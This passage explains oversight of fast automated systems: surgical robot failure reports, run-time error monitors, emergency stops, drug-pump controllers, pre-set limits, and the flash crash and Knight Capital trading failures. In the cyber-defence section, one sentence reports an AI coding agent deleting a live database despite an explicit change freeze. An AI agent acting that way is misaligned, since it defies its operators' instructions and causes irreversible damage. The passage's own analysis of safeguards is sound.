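Electrical faults had the highest share of injuries, possibly because a spark can burn tissue before anyone reacts, whereas a team that notices a broken piece can search for and remove it. When the system reported an error, the team could restart it or finish without the robot, and 62% of the reports of these errors describe a switch to another technique. The comparison is rough because people may be more likely to report a spark if it injures someone.

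In 1,019 cases, the team detected the malfunction before it could do any harm, because the operation had not started. Teams postponed 20 of those operations and carried out two without the robot.

The reports are weak evidence about causes. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of them, and most reports of deaths gave little or no information about what had happened. The number of reports per operation also rose sharply in 2013, which Alemzadeh and colleagues partly attribute to publicity and a change in the manufacturer's reporting practice. They treat their counts as lower bounds because many events go unreported. Late harms are probably especially easy to miss, because someone has to connect an infection a week after surgery with an instrument that appeared to work normally, and then file a report.

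These figures are now historical, although Keenan and colleagues still relied on them in July 2026. A newer analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), covers 66,651 reports and an estimated 15.9 million operations from January 2015 to June 2025. There were 55.2 reported injuries and 3.1 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, which implies roughly 8,800 reported injuries and 490 reported deaths in all.

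The combined rate of about 58 per 100,000 is lower than the earlier 83, but this does not prove robotic surgery became safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by the number of US operations, while the newer rate's denominator of 15.9 million is probably a worldwide total, and hospitals outside the United States may send fewer reports to the FDA. Within the newer data, the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had a reported injury rate about 30 times that of the X and Xi models. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients prospectively to check such differences. Long enough follow-up could also capture harms that appear after discharge.

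Australian data have similar gaps. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* found only 140 reports on robotic joint surgery from 2012 to 2025, of which industry submitted 137. National counts of operations were available for just two of those years, so the study could not calculate how the rate of problems had changed.

### The TruDi navigation system

A surgeon may also miss an injury because the equipment shows the instrument in the wrong place. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation from February 2026, describes lawsuits and reports to the FDA that contain this allegation about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The surgeon moves the instruments by hand, not with a robot, and TruDi displays where they are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, which distributed TruDi, announced in 2021 that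 the software would use machine learning.

The FDA received reports of at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. In one report, the surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. In two others, patients had strokes after injury to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued, blaming the same system for their injuries. In the first case, from June 2022, the patient's lawyer told a judge that nothing in the surgeon's own records showed that the surgeon knew the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, was near. The stroke became apparent only after the patient had left the hospital. In the second case, from May 2023, the lawsuit describes blood spraying from the artery during the operation, and the patient had a stroke the same day.

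None of this establishes that the AI was at fault. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. Acclarent denied the allegations in both lawsuits, which were still in progress, and said it had neither designed nor manufactured TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The FDA warns that such reports may be incomplete and cannot by themselves show what caused an injury.

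TruDi had been on sale for about three years before it gained AI, and in that time the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show how much the risk changed, because the later period is longer and surgeons may have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems.

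If the allegations are true, the software was faulty before the operation began, and the fault affected the information the surgeon needed to notice the danger. The surgeon had full control of the instrument and could have stopped at any moment, but a display that showed the instrument in a safe place would have given no reason to stop.

Faults in medical devices can also stay hidden long after the devices go on sale. Reuters cites a study of 182 recalls involving 60 AI-enabled devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of FDA authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The other 57% came after a year or more, during which doctors could have been using a faulty device without knowing it.

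### What stopping and slowing can achieve

A stop button prevents what the machine would have done next. It helps when someone can see the machine drifting or when the machine reports a fault, but not when the harm is still invisible, because nobody has a reason to press it. By the time the harm appears, the operation may have been over for days.

Slowing the machine gives people useful extra time only if something looks wrong, and a cut into a hidden tumour may look normal throughout. A slower machine may still be safer, for example if it cuts more accurately, which would make failures less likely without anyone having to intervene. But a hot instrument that moves slowly stays longer beside the same tissue and may heat more of it, which could increase the risk of burns that appear days later.

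Other measures must cover the time before and after the action. Testing an instrument's insulation and approving the robot's plan before it cuts can catch existing faults. After the operation, doctors have to actively look for injuries. Maglic and colleagues warn that worsening pain, a swollen abdomen or an unexplained fast heartbeat is not a normal part of recovery from keyhole surgery and needs investigation. Since many patients are home by then, somebody has to tell them which signs to watch for and whom to call.

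Late discovery can also expose other patients to the same fault. Suppose a robot performs four tumour operations a day and pathology results take three days. If its calibration slips, it could operate on 12 more patients before the first bad result arrives. Stopping the robot then would protect only later patients. If the hospital waited for each result before starting the next operation, the robot could perform only one operation every three days.

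## Automatic monitors and emergency stops

A person can respond only to signs they can perceive, but a robot's own sensors may pick up a fault earlier. A run-time monitor is software that checks a system while it operates and gives a warning, or slows or stops the system, when the system breaks a limit. A monitor is useful only if it detects faults correctly and its response leaves the patient safer.

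### From gesture to alarm

A monitor for robotic stitching might work as follows:

1. It reads the robot's motion many times a second, including the position of each instrument tip and the angle of each gripper.
2. It infers the current gesture, such as pushing the needle through tissue or pulling the thread.
3. It compares the motion or force with what is safe for that gesture.
4. If the difference is large enough, it warns the surgeon, slows the robot or stops it.

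The monitor needs to identify the gesture because the same movement can be right during one gesture and wrong during another. A gripper should open to let go of a thread but stay closed while it carries a needle. A monitor with a single limit for the whole operation would have to let the gripper open at any time, so it would miss a dropped needle.

Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, tested this idea at the University of Virginia. Five people new to the console steered a research robot through ten error-free runs of a task in which they moved blocks to simulate removing dead tissue. The software set its limits for each step at the highest and lowest positions and gripper angles from those runs. The team then corrupted the recorded commands to make the instrument jump or drop its block, and used video to check whether a failure followed.

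With the tightest limits, the monitor predicted all 10 failures caused by sudden jumps, but it also raised false alarms in 7 of the 10 runs where nothing went wrong. With limits one standard deviation looser, it raised no false alarms but missed all 10 failures. Dropped blocks were easier to predict, and both settings caught all six. The looser setting reduced the false alarms from two to one but gave 3 seconds less warning.

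*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) replaced the fixed limits with two neural networks, one to identify the gesture and another to judge whether it contained an error. The study used 39 recordings of people suturing a practice model with a da Vinci research robot, and 115 simulated block transfers. *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh, 2022) used a network to compare each new stretch of motion with many correct examples and decide by majority vote whether it contained an error.

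The two later papers measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of errors detected):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | Task | Accuracy | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, tight limits | Block transfer with sudden jumps | 10 of 10 failures, 7 false alarms | 1.7 s before the failure |
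| 2019, tight limits | Block transfer with drops | 6 of 6 failures, 2 false alarms | 14.4 s before the failure |
| 2020 | Suturing | F1 of 0.76 | 0.06 s after the error |
| 2020 | Simulated block transfer | F1 of 0.88 | 1.7 s after the error |
| 2022 | Suturing and needle passing | F1 of up to 0.95 | Computing time only |

The two times in the 2020 paper are average delays, although its abstract calls them "reaction time windows", which could suggest time left to act. A needle cutting at 2 mm/s would travel 3.4 mm in 1.7 seconds, more than half of the kidney robot's 6 mm margin. The delays vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 1 second for suturing and 5.7 seconds for block transfer. In suturing, the monitor detected 44% of the errors before they happened.

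Identifying the gesture takes time. A version that ignored gestures detected suturing errors 0.22 seconds early on average, but its F1 score fell to 0.72.

Li and colleagues report computing times of about 2 to 15 milliseconds for their comparison networks. But each calculation uses 30 samples of motion, which would span about 2 seconds at the reduced sampling rate, so these short computing times do not guarantee fast detection. Li and colleagues also gave the networks the correct gesture. In an operation, another network would have to identify the gesture and would sometimes be wrong.

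### Monitors since 2025

Some newer monitors trigger a recovery as well as an alarm. The tissue-pulling robot that Thompson and colleagues tested signalled for human help, but *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a system for general-purpose robots that starts a prepared recovery routine by itself. The system detected 11 of 12 failures in a simulated tool-sorting task and 15 of 18 when a real robot packed reels, and 13 of those 15 recoveries succeeded. It never triggered a recovery needlessly in 80 trials, and it took about 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations.

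A 0.2-second delay would use up little of the 3 seconds a surgical supervisor has. But a surgical robot cannot undo a cut the way a robot that fumbles a reel can pick it up and try again.

*CARES* (2025) reports that surgical error detection still relies on experienced surgeons watching operations and reviewing them afterwards, and proposes a group of AI agents for the job. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026) continues the Virginia work.

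### False alarms when errors are rare

A monitor can look accurate in a laboratory and still give mostly false alarms in practice, because errors are usually much more common in test data than in real operations. In the 2020 suturing data, 144 of 793 gestures (18%) contained an error, compared with about 43% in the 2022 data. Many of these errors were minor, such as needing several attempts to position a needle.

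The share of alarms that are real depends on the error rate *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

*share of real alarms = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

When given the correct gesture, the 2020 suturing network detected 76% of errors and wrongly flagged 27% of correct motion. The table applies these rates to 10,000 gestures. The last row uses the 2022 monitor and assumes its precision and recall were both 0.95, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.8%.

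| Monitor and error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 monitor, 18% | 1,368 | 432 | 2,214 | 38% |
| 2020 monitor, 1% | 76 | 24 | 2,673 | 3% |
| 2022 monitor, 1% | 95 | 5 | about 370 | 20% |

If one gesture in a hundred contained an error, the 2020 monitor would interrupt the surgeon about once every four gestures, almost always when there was no error. Even with the much better 2022 monitor, four out of five alarms would be false. Surgeons might reasonably start to ignore either monitor.

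Making a monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The right balance depends on what the monitor does when it detects something. If *q* is the probability that an error is real, *M* the harm that a response would prevent and *F* the harm of responding needlessly, the monitor should respond when

*q > F / (F + M)*

If an error would do 99 times as much harm as a needless slowdown, the robot should slow down once the probability of an error passes 1%. If the same error would do only four times as much harm as a needless emergency stop, the robot should stop only once the probability passes 20%. A monitor can therefore slow the robot on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before stopping it.

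### Emergency stops on the kidney robot

The Johns Hopkins kidney robot has several independent ways to limit harm. An assistant can pull the cutting tool's power cable, which stops the current immediately. The assistant can also make the arms reject all commands from the computer, and the arms then hold the tools still instead of letting them fall. The supervisor can halt the robot through software within one control period. This halt bypasses the planning software, so it does not have to wait for the robot to finish a step. A speed limit also works continuously, without anyone having to notice a problem.

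The layers are useful because each covers a different failure. If the supervisor's computer froze, the assistant could still cut the power. But the robot's software cannot control the electrosurgical generator, so halting the arms does not turn off the current. A needle that stopped in tissue would keep heating it until somebody switched the current off. A complete stop may therefore require two people to act.

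The power cut and the software halt also depend on a person recognising the danger. The software checks for collisions between the arms and tools, but a supervisor triggered the experiment's one emergency halt. Kilmer and colleagues suggest that later versions could automatically make a new plan when the neural network is uncertain about the anatomy, and use a pressure sensor to detect when the suction cup loses its grip.

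### The three layers of RoboAssist

In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built more automatic protection into a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon. They tested it in simulated operations without a patient.

While the robot is walking, software slows it as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon and stops it at the boundary. During a handover, the robot has to reach into the surgeon's space, so an AI model checks camera images for unexpected closeness or movement. If the model detects a risk, the robot moves away and can resume once the model classifies the situation as safe. A separate supervisor program monitors force, joint speed and shaking, and can override the other two layers. If it stops the robot, the robot can't restart until it receives an outside signal to recover.

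The force check responded in about 20 milliseconds, while the camera-based check took 4.8 seconds. At a hypothetical 100 mm/s, the robot's hand would move 2 mm in the first case and 48 cm in the second. The comparison is inexact because the two timings start from different events. A force sensor also generally detects a collision only after contact, whereas a camera can show one coming.

In tests where the hazard was hidden from the cameras, turning on the supervisor program raised the rate of protective responses from 40% to 100%. There were only five such trials, but the result makes sense because a force sensor works without a clear view.

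### Do machines always notice first?

An automatic monitor can detect an error later than a person does, even though computers can process a sensor reading in milliseconds. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), five people believed they were teaching a robot arm to sort pipes and joints into bins, but the researchers had programmed its movements and mistakes in advance. On average, the participants' faces changed 0.02 seconds before the moment when people reviewing the video were certain that an error was occurring. An algorithm detected the errors about 6 seconds after that moment.

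The comparison heavily favoured the people because the algorithm's only evidence was their facial expressions. It could not detect an error until somebody reacted, and it then needed several signs within a 3.67-second window so that a twitch would not trigger it. The participants had also just demonstrated the task, so they knew what the robot should do. Their reaction times varied widely, and people change expression much faster than they decide to press a stop control.

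The experiment therefore shows that machines are not always faster than people, but not that people are usually faster. RoboAssist's two response times suggest that machines are very fast when danger shows up as a measurement crossing a limit, such as excessive force, but can be slow when they have to interpret a scene. An attentive person who knows the task may interpret the same scene at a glance.

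### A robot that corrects its own mistakes

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot, corrects errors as part of its normal operation. In an experiment its developers described in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, the robot gripped, clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It completed all 17 steps on each gallbladder without human intervention.

The robot had learned from recordings of people performing the procedure, and it used two neural networks. The first processed the camera images and selected an instruction in ordinary language, either the next step or a correction such as moving an arm to one side. The second converted the instruction and images into movements. If the gripper missed the duct, the first network could detect this in the new images and output an instruction to adjust the gripper's position.

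SRT-H took longer than an expert surgeon, which would give a supervisor more time to react. But because the robot corrects its own mistakes, the supervisor cannot easily tell when the gripper first drifts off target whether the robot is failing or about to recover. Intervening at every drift would interrupt many successful corrections, but waiting to see whether the robot recovers would use up the time left to intervene.

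A supervisor could decide whether to let the robot proceed based on whether its next movement can be undone. It may be reasonable to let the robot try again after it misses a duct, but not to let it cut the wrong one. Kilmer and colleagues object to this style of control for tumour removal because a cut into a tumour is often both invisible and irreversible. They instead had a person check each plan before the cut. Their objection is strong for hidden tumours but weaker for a missed grip, because the camera can show the miss and the robot can try again.

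As with the kidney robot, eight successes leave considerable doubt about rare failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) addresses the related problem of detecting failures in robots that learn by imitation.

### When stopping is not safe

Emergency stops are based on the assumption that a motionless machine is in a safe state, meaning that people can leave it that way without causing further harm. This is usually true when the danger comes from the machine's own movement, but it can be false when the machine is preventing some other harm.

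Suppose a robot is clamping a torn artery when an emergency stop is triggered. If the arm freezes with the clamp closed, the surgeon gains time, but if the stop cuts power to the gripper and the clamp opens, the patient starts bleeding again. Keeping the clamp closed is safe only for a limited time, because a clamp on the kidney's main artery, for example, deprives the kidney of blood.

If the patient is actively bleeding, an emergency stop may prevent another cut but does nothing about the blood loss. The robot may need to keep its suction running or maintain pressure on the vessel until the surgeon takes over. If a needle is halfway through tissue, holding it still may be safe for a moment, but the patient's breathing can move the tissue against the rigid needle and enlarge the hole. Pulling the needle out automatically could also cause a tear, so the best response may be to let the arm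 yield slightly while the surgeon takes control.

Some monitors make a stop hard to reverse. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes one that checks safety conditions before and after every action. After it halts the robot, it rejects all further actions so that the planning software cannot override the stop. This is sensible if the plan is faulty, but during a bleed it would block the robot from applying a clamp. A surgical version would need a short list of protective actions that remain available after a stop, or a surgeon who can take over immediately.

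### Automatic blood-pressure control

Drug infusions show clearly why stopping can be dangerous. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, tested a controller that read a pig's blood pressure every 5 seconds and adjusted a drug pump. It used a standard formula:

*u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫e(t)dt + K_d de(t)/dt*

Here *u* is the infusion rate and *e* is the gap between the measured pressure and the target. The three terms respond to the current gap, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. The constants *K* set the strength of each response.

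In one pig, the controller used clevidipine to lower blood pressure. In the trials with a single target, once the pressure first came within 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) of the target, it was in that range for about 94% of the remaining time. In the other pig, the controller used norepinephrine to raise the pressure while surgeons in training removed the spleen and both kidneys. The pressure was in range for only 57% of the time and never settled. Each drug was tested in a different pig during ongoing surgery, so the trials cannot show which drug the controller handles better.

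Sriram and colleagues say the second animal was probably in shock from blood loss and needed a transfusion. The controller responded to the low pressure with the only treatment it had. A person who could see the bleeding should have overridden it and given blood.

A more successful controller could have made the bleeding harder to notice. If it had steadily increased the drug to keep the pressure normal, the monitor would have looked healthy while the animal continued to lose blood, which is the kind of masking Bainbridge warned about. The rising dose would have been the warning sign. The controller had a maximum infusion rate, which the team raised between trials if the controller had reached it. With a patient, reaching the maximum should prompt someone to look for the cause.

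People should also override the controller when they have good reason to distrust its sensor. The paper cites a study of heart and blood-vessel surgery in which a common distortion affected 30.7% of patients and made their systolic pressure (the peak with each heartbeat) read 28.5 mmHg too high on average. With that error, a controller aiming for a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg would hold the patient at about 92. A clinician might notice that the pressure wave looked wrong or that the patient seemed much sicker than expected at the displayed pressure.

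Overriding the controller should usually leave the drug running. Norepinephrine has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so the blood pressure of a patient who depends on it could fall to a dangerous level soon after the pump stops. Sriram and colleagues propose a "safe mode" that continues the infusion at a fixed rate within set limits and sounds a loud alarm. This gives staff time to respond, although the fixed rate could be wrong if the controller had already been acting on faulty sensor readings.

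Human control can also be slow and prone to error. The paper cites a study in which intensive-care nurses with detailed instructions took a median of 32 minutes to reach the target blood pressure with norepinephrine. Another study found errors in 60% of infusions from programmable pumps, including cases where staff bypassed the dose limits, though most caused no harm. The case for overriding a controller is strongest when a person knows something the controller cannot measure, such as that the patient is bleeding.

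## Setting limits before the machine acts

A surgeon who presses a stop control and a clinician who overrides a drug pump both have to decide while the machine is running. With pre-authorised limits, a responsible person makes the main decision earlier, by setting bounds within which the machine may act at full speed without further approval. For example, a clinician might let a pump adjust a drug between two rates but require a new order for any higher rate.

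| Arrangement | When the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Just before every action | The machine has to wait, and a person who gets many requests may stop checking them |
| Pre-authorised limits | Before a whole series of actions | The limits may be wrong or too wide |
| Reviewing afterwards | When the action is over | The review comes too late for harm that nobody can undo |

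The difference between the first two depends partly on what counts as one action. Suppose a surgeon approves a 30 mm cut by the Johns Hopkins kidney robot. At 2 mm/s the cut takes 15 seconds, and the control software updates the cutting arm 500 times a second, or 7,500 times in all. The surgeon has approved a single action if the whole cut counts as one, but if each update counts as an action, the approved path is a pre-authorised limit.

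### Approving a surgical plan

Kilmer and colleagues call plan approval the robot's principal safeguard against unintended cutting. The software displays each planned cut, and the cutting arm cannot move until the supervisor accepts it. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the robot takes a new picture and plans again. The needle is still during this check, so the supervisor can take half a minute over a judgement that would have to be made in less than 3 seconds during the cut. In a real operation, the check prolongs the kidney's time without blood if the surgeon has clamped its supply.

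Supervisors asked for a new plan when the robot's estimate of the anatomy differed substantially from what they could see. These differences arose because the software had not separated the kidney cleanly from its background. Eight of the 20 requests came in a single operation, while two operations needed none. Nobody carried out the rejected plans, so the experiment cannot show how many of them would have cut into a tumour.

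Approval is also only as reliable as the information behind the plan. Asking the simpler version of the robot for a new plan would have achieved nothing, because it never updated its picture of the tissue. A limit set for soft tissue therefore needs to expire once the tissue has moved.

Marano and colleagues want developers to state, for each automated function, where and under what conditions it may operate, how uncertain it is, how it can fail and how it hands over control. Developers should also state who may override it and which supervisor is accountable. For a hypothetical stitching robot, the declaration might restrict it to clearly visible tissue that is not bleeding, and give both the console surgeon and the bedside assistant the right to stop it. If those rights are settled beforehand, the team does not lose time during a sudden bleed working out who is in charge. Marano and colleagues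 derived these principles from a literature review and have not yet validated their framework in practice.

### Timing errors in robot-assisted mammography

Limits can also protect people from acting at the wrong moment. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses the hazards of MammoBot, a pair of robotic arms under development at the University of York. The arms support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions a breast X-ray requires. Staff cannot hold these patients because of the radiation.

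The team divided the examination into eight steps and, for each, considered what would happen if an action were missing, unwanted, too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They then listed unsafe things that the radiographer or the patient might do. Many of the hazards could arise with all the equipment working, and most of these came from actions that would be reasonable a few seconds later. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it had settled, or trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient was still. A patient might move before the arms had returned to rest.

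Training cannot be relied on to fix this. Patients may meet the robot only once every three years, so they have no chance to practise, and they may be anxious, tired or in pain. Radiographers may misread the display or trust the robot too much. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore changed the requirements so that safety would depend less on good timing:

- The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are motionless, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time.
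- After a change of posture or an interruption, the system enforces a minimum waiting period before it plans a movement or allows an X-ray.
- After an interruption, a fault or an unexpected movement by the patient, the system checks the posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness again.

Under the original requirements, the robot should respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second. In the revised version, that second starts only once the safety conditions hold.

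With these locks, pressing the X-ray button too early causes a delay instead of a wasted dose of radiation, but the locks don't prevent harm when someone acts too late. A patient in pain needs the arms to stop at once, so the team gave stop requests a separate high-priority channel that works whatever the interface is showing.

The analysis is based on a model of the examination and on expert judgement. MammoBot is a prototype, and nobody has measured how many errors the locks would prevent. Extra confirmations could keep a patient in an uncomfortable position longer, or become so routine that the radiographer gives them without looking.

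### Reversible actions in cyber defence

Human approval is often too slow in cyber defence, where software may have to isolate a computer while an attacker is copying data from it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve each response would only give the appearance of oversight, and that organisations would end up dropping the step. Ghanem instead proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person defines in advance what the software may do by itself. An action belongs in the envelope only if the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate.

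The software acts at full speed within preset limits, and people audit its actions afterwards. It must wait for approval before acting outside those limits. If an action outside them cannot wait, the software may not take it.

Blocking an internet address qualifies if the block expires automatically. Disconnecting a live server qualifies only if somebody has tested a way to restore it automatically. Otherwise a person has to approve each disconnection. Retraining the detection software on new data always needs a person's decision, because an attacker may have tampered with the data. Any change to the envelope itself also needs a person's decision.

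Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistake even if nobody notices it. If the software wrongly blocks 200 customers for 10 minutes (invented figures), they lose at most 2,000 customer-minutes of service. But a customer may miss an urgent payment during the block, and lifting the block does not undo that, so someone still has to judge what delay is tolerable.

Besides reversibility, Ghanem considers how much harm a wrong action could do, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the decision. A further criterion is time pressure, which Ghanem defines as

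*time available for the decision / time a competent person needs to review it*

If this ratio is below 1, approving each action cannot work. This is the same comparison as between the intervention window and the intervention time, but applied to approval before an action instead of rescue during it.

Ghanem also cites a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. A snapshot made the deletion reversible, which protected the data when the instruction had not.

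The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. Ghanem limits it to software and says that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often cannot be reversed. In surgery, a robot can move a camera back or release tissue it is holding gently, but it cannot undo a cut or a burn. Clamping an artery is reversible only until the tissue beyond the clamp has gone too long without blood. A strict reversibility test would let a surgical robot move its camera freely but require a surgeon to approve every cut, which is roughly how the kidney robot works.

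### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Such limits have had a full-scale test in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and securities markets.

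A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program with one limit, which WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes. It sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time:

*contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute*

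This limit was flawed because volume could rise without more people wanting to keep the contracts. High-frequency traders bought some of them and, according to CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, often tried to sell them within seconds. Each resale added to the volume, which allowed the program to sell faster even though few lasting buyers had arrived. If volume rose from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute (invented figures), the program's sales would rise from 1,800 to 5,400.

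The same investor had sold at least this much within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

The timeline below combines the official findings with details from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and Drum's *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010).

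| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes, having continued to sell as prices rose |

By the time trading paused, outstanding buy orders for the E-Mini had shrunk to 1% of their level earlier that day. Stop Logic, a function the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had set up in advance, triggered the pause. IFM (2011) explains that Stop Logic is meant to keep a fall from triggering stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. Such pauses were not unusual, with 77 in CME's markets in 2010.

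In slides from that May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) placed the start of the rebound at the pause. This timing does not prove that the pause caused the rebound, because we cannot observe what the market would have done without it. But the program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, so the recovery cannot be due to the seller leaving the market and must have come from more buyers entering it.

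The five-second pause was far too short for anyone to work out what was happening. The regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their findings. The pause probably helped anyway by letting buy orders accumulate, including orders from other programs.

The pause also covered only one market. Buyers for many individual shares disappeared at about the same time, and some shares briefly traded at absurd prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of shortly before. So part of the remedy was to undo the damage, which is possible for a trade if everyone accepts the rules for cancelling it.

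### Knight Capital

Two years later, a software error that lasted about 45 minutes cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was installing new trading code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the rest. The firm had also reused the old code's activation setting to switch on the new code.

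When orders with this setting reached the eighth server on 1 August 2012, the old code started and did not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no software enforced it. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on people watching it. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

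The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, and at that rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. No one watching a screen could have enforced the limit that quickly, but software that blocked new orders could have. Even a block that took a full minute would have prevented most of the damage. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

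While the system was still trading, staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers as well. They had missed a much better opportunity to intervene earlier that morning. From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old code in an error message. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

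Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, adopted in 2010.

### Trading halts and shut-off rules

Regulators and exchanges responded to the flash crash with halts that last much longer than five seconds. DWW's *SEC Issues Flash Crash Report*, a law firm's note from the time, argued that five minutes would give buyers a chance to catch up, but also reported doubts that this would be enough. Compliance Week described an early proposal to pause any of certain stocks that moved 10% within five minutes. The main US rules now work at three levels:

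| Level | What triggers the rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A single stock | The price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average, usually 5% either side for large companies, and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in the stock pauses for five minutes |
| The whole stock market | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | The first two falls halt trading for 15 minutes, unless they come late in the day, and the third ends trading for the day |
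| A single broker | An order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or looks like a mistake or a duplicate | The broker's own controls must block the order |

The SEC made the single-stock bands permanent in 2019 and the market-wide halts permanent in 2022. The market access rule also requires brokers to review their controls regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to maintain a "kill functionality" that lets them cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

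The bands and the broker's checks are true pre-authorised limits because software enforces them before a trade takes place. Someone still has to decide to use a kill switch, and Knight's staff kept trying to repair their system while it traded.

### Do limits restore human control?

The case for pre-authorised limits is an answer to Wiener's worry that a fast machine may finish before anyone can criticise what it is doing:

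1. While a fast machine is acting, a person may have too little time to judge each action.
2. Before the machine starts, the person has more time.
3. The person can use that time to define which actions or results are acceptable.
4. Software can enforce those limits faster than the machine can break them.
5. The machine's actions therefore stay within what the person accepted.

Wiener wanted people to be sure of a machine's whole purpose before starting it. Setting limits is less demanding, because the person only has to rule out what would be unacceptable. However, the person then controls only the range of possible results, not the machine's choices within it.

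The third premise is doubtful because nobody can foresee every case. Knight blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but the rule did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders did. The reply is to limit effects instead of listing causes. A cap on the firm's total position would have worked against any fault that made the position grow, including one involving forgotten code. In surgery, a minimum distance from an artery would apply whatever made the needle drift. This is a good reply where the machine can measure the effect, but it also requires a safe response when the limit is reached, and in an unforeseen case the planned response may be wrong.

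A limit can also be so loose that it hardly restricts anything. The program that sold the E-Mini contracts was limited to 9% of volume, and selling at that rate still contributed to a crash. Its owner could have added a minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute. The owner could also have tested the program against a market in which most of the volume came from rapid resales. Such tests can reveal a loose limit before it does harm. But a tight limit also stops harmless actions, and the people who have to deal with the interruptions may then ask for a looser one.

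Hidden harm is a more serious problem for the fourth premise. Software can enforce a limit only on something it can measure, and a robot whose picture of the anatomy is wrong could cut into a tumour while its data shows a safe distance. Designers can widen the margin to allow for measurement error, require a new image before each cut, and limit how many times a machine acts before anyone knows the results. For example, a hospital could cap the number of operations a new robot performs while it waits for pathology reports, so that a hidden fault would affect fewer patients, although this would not help the first one.

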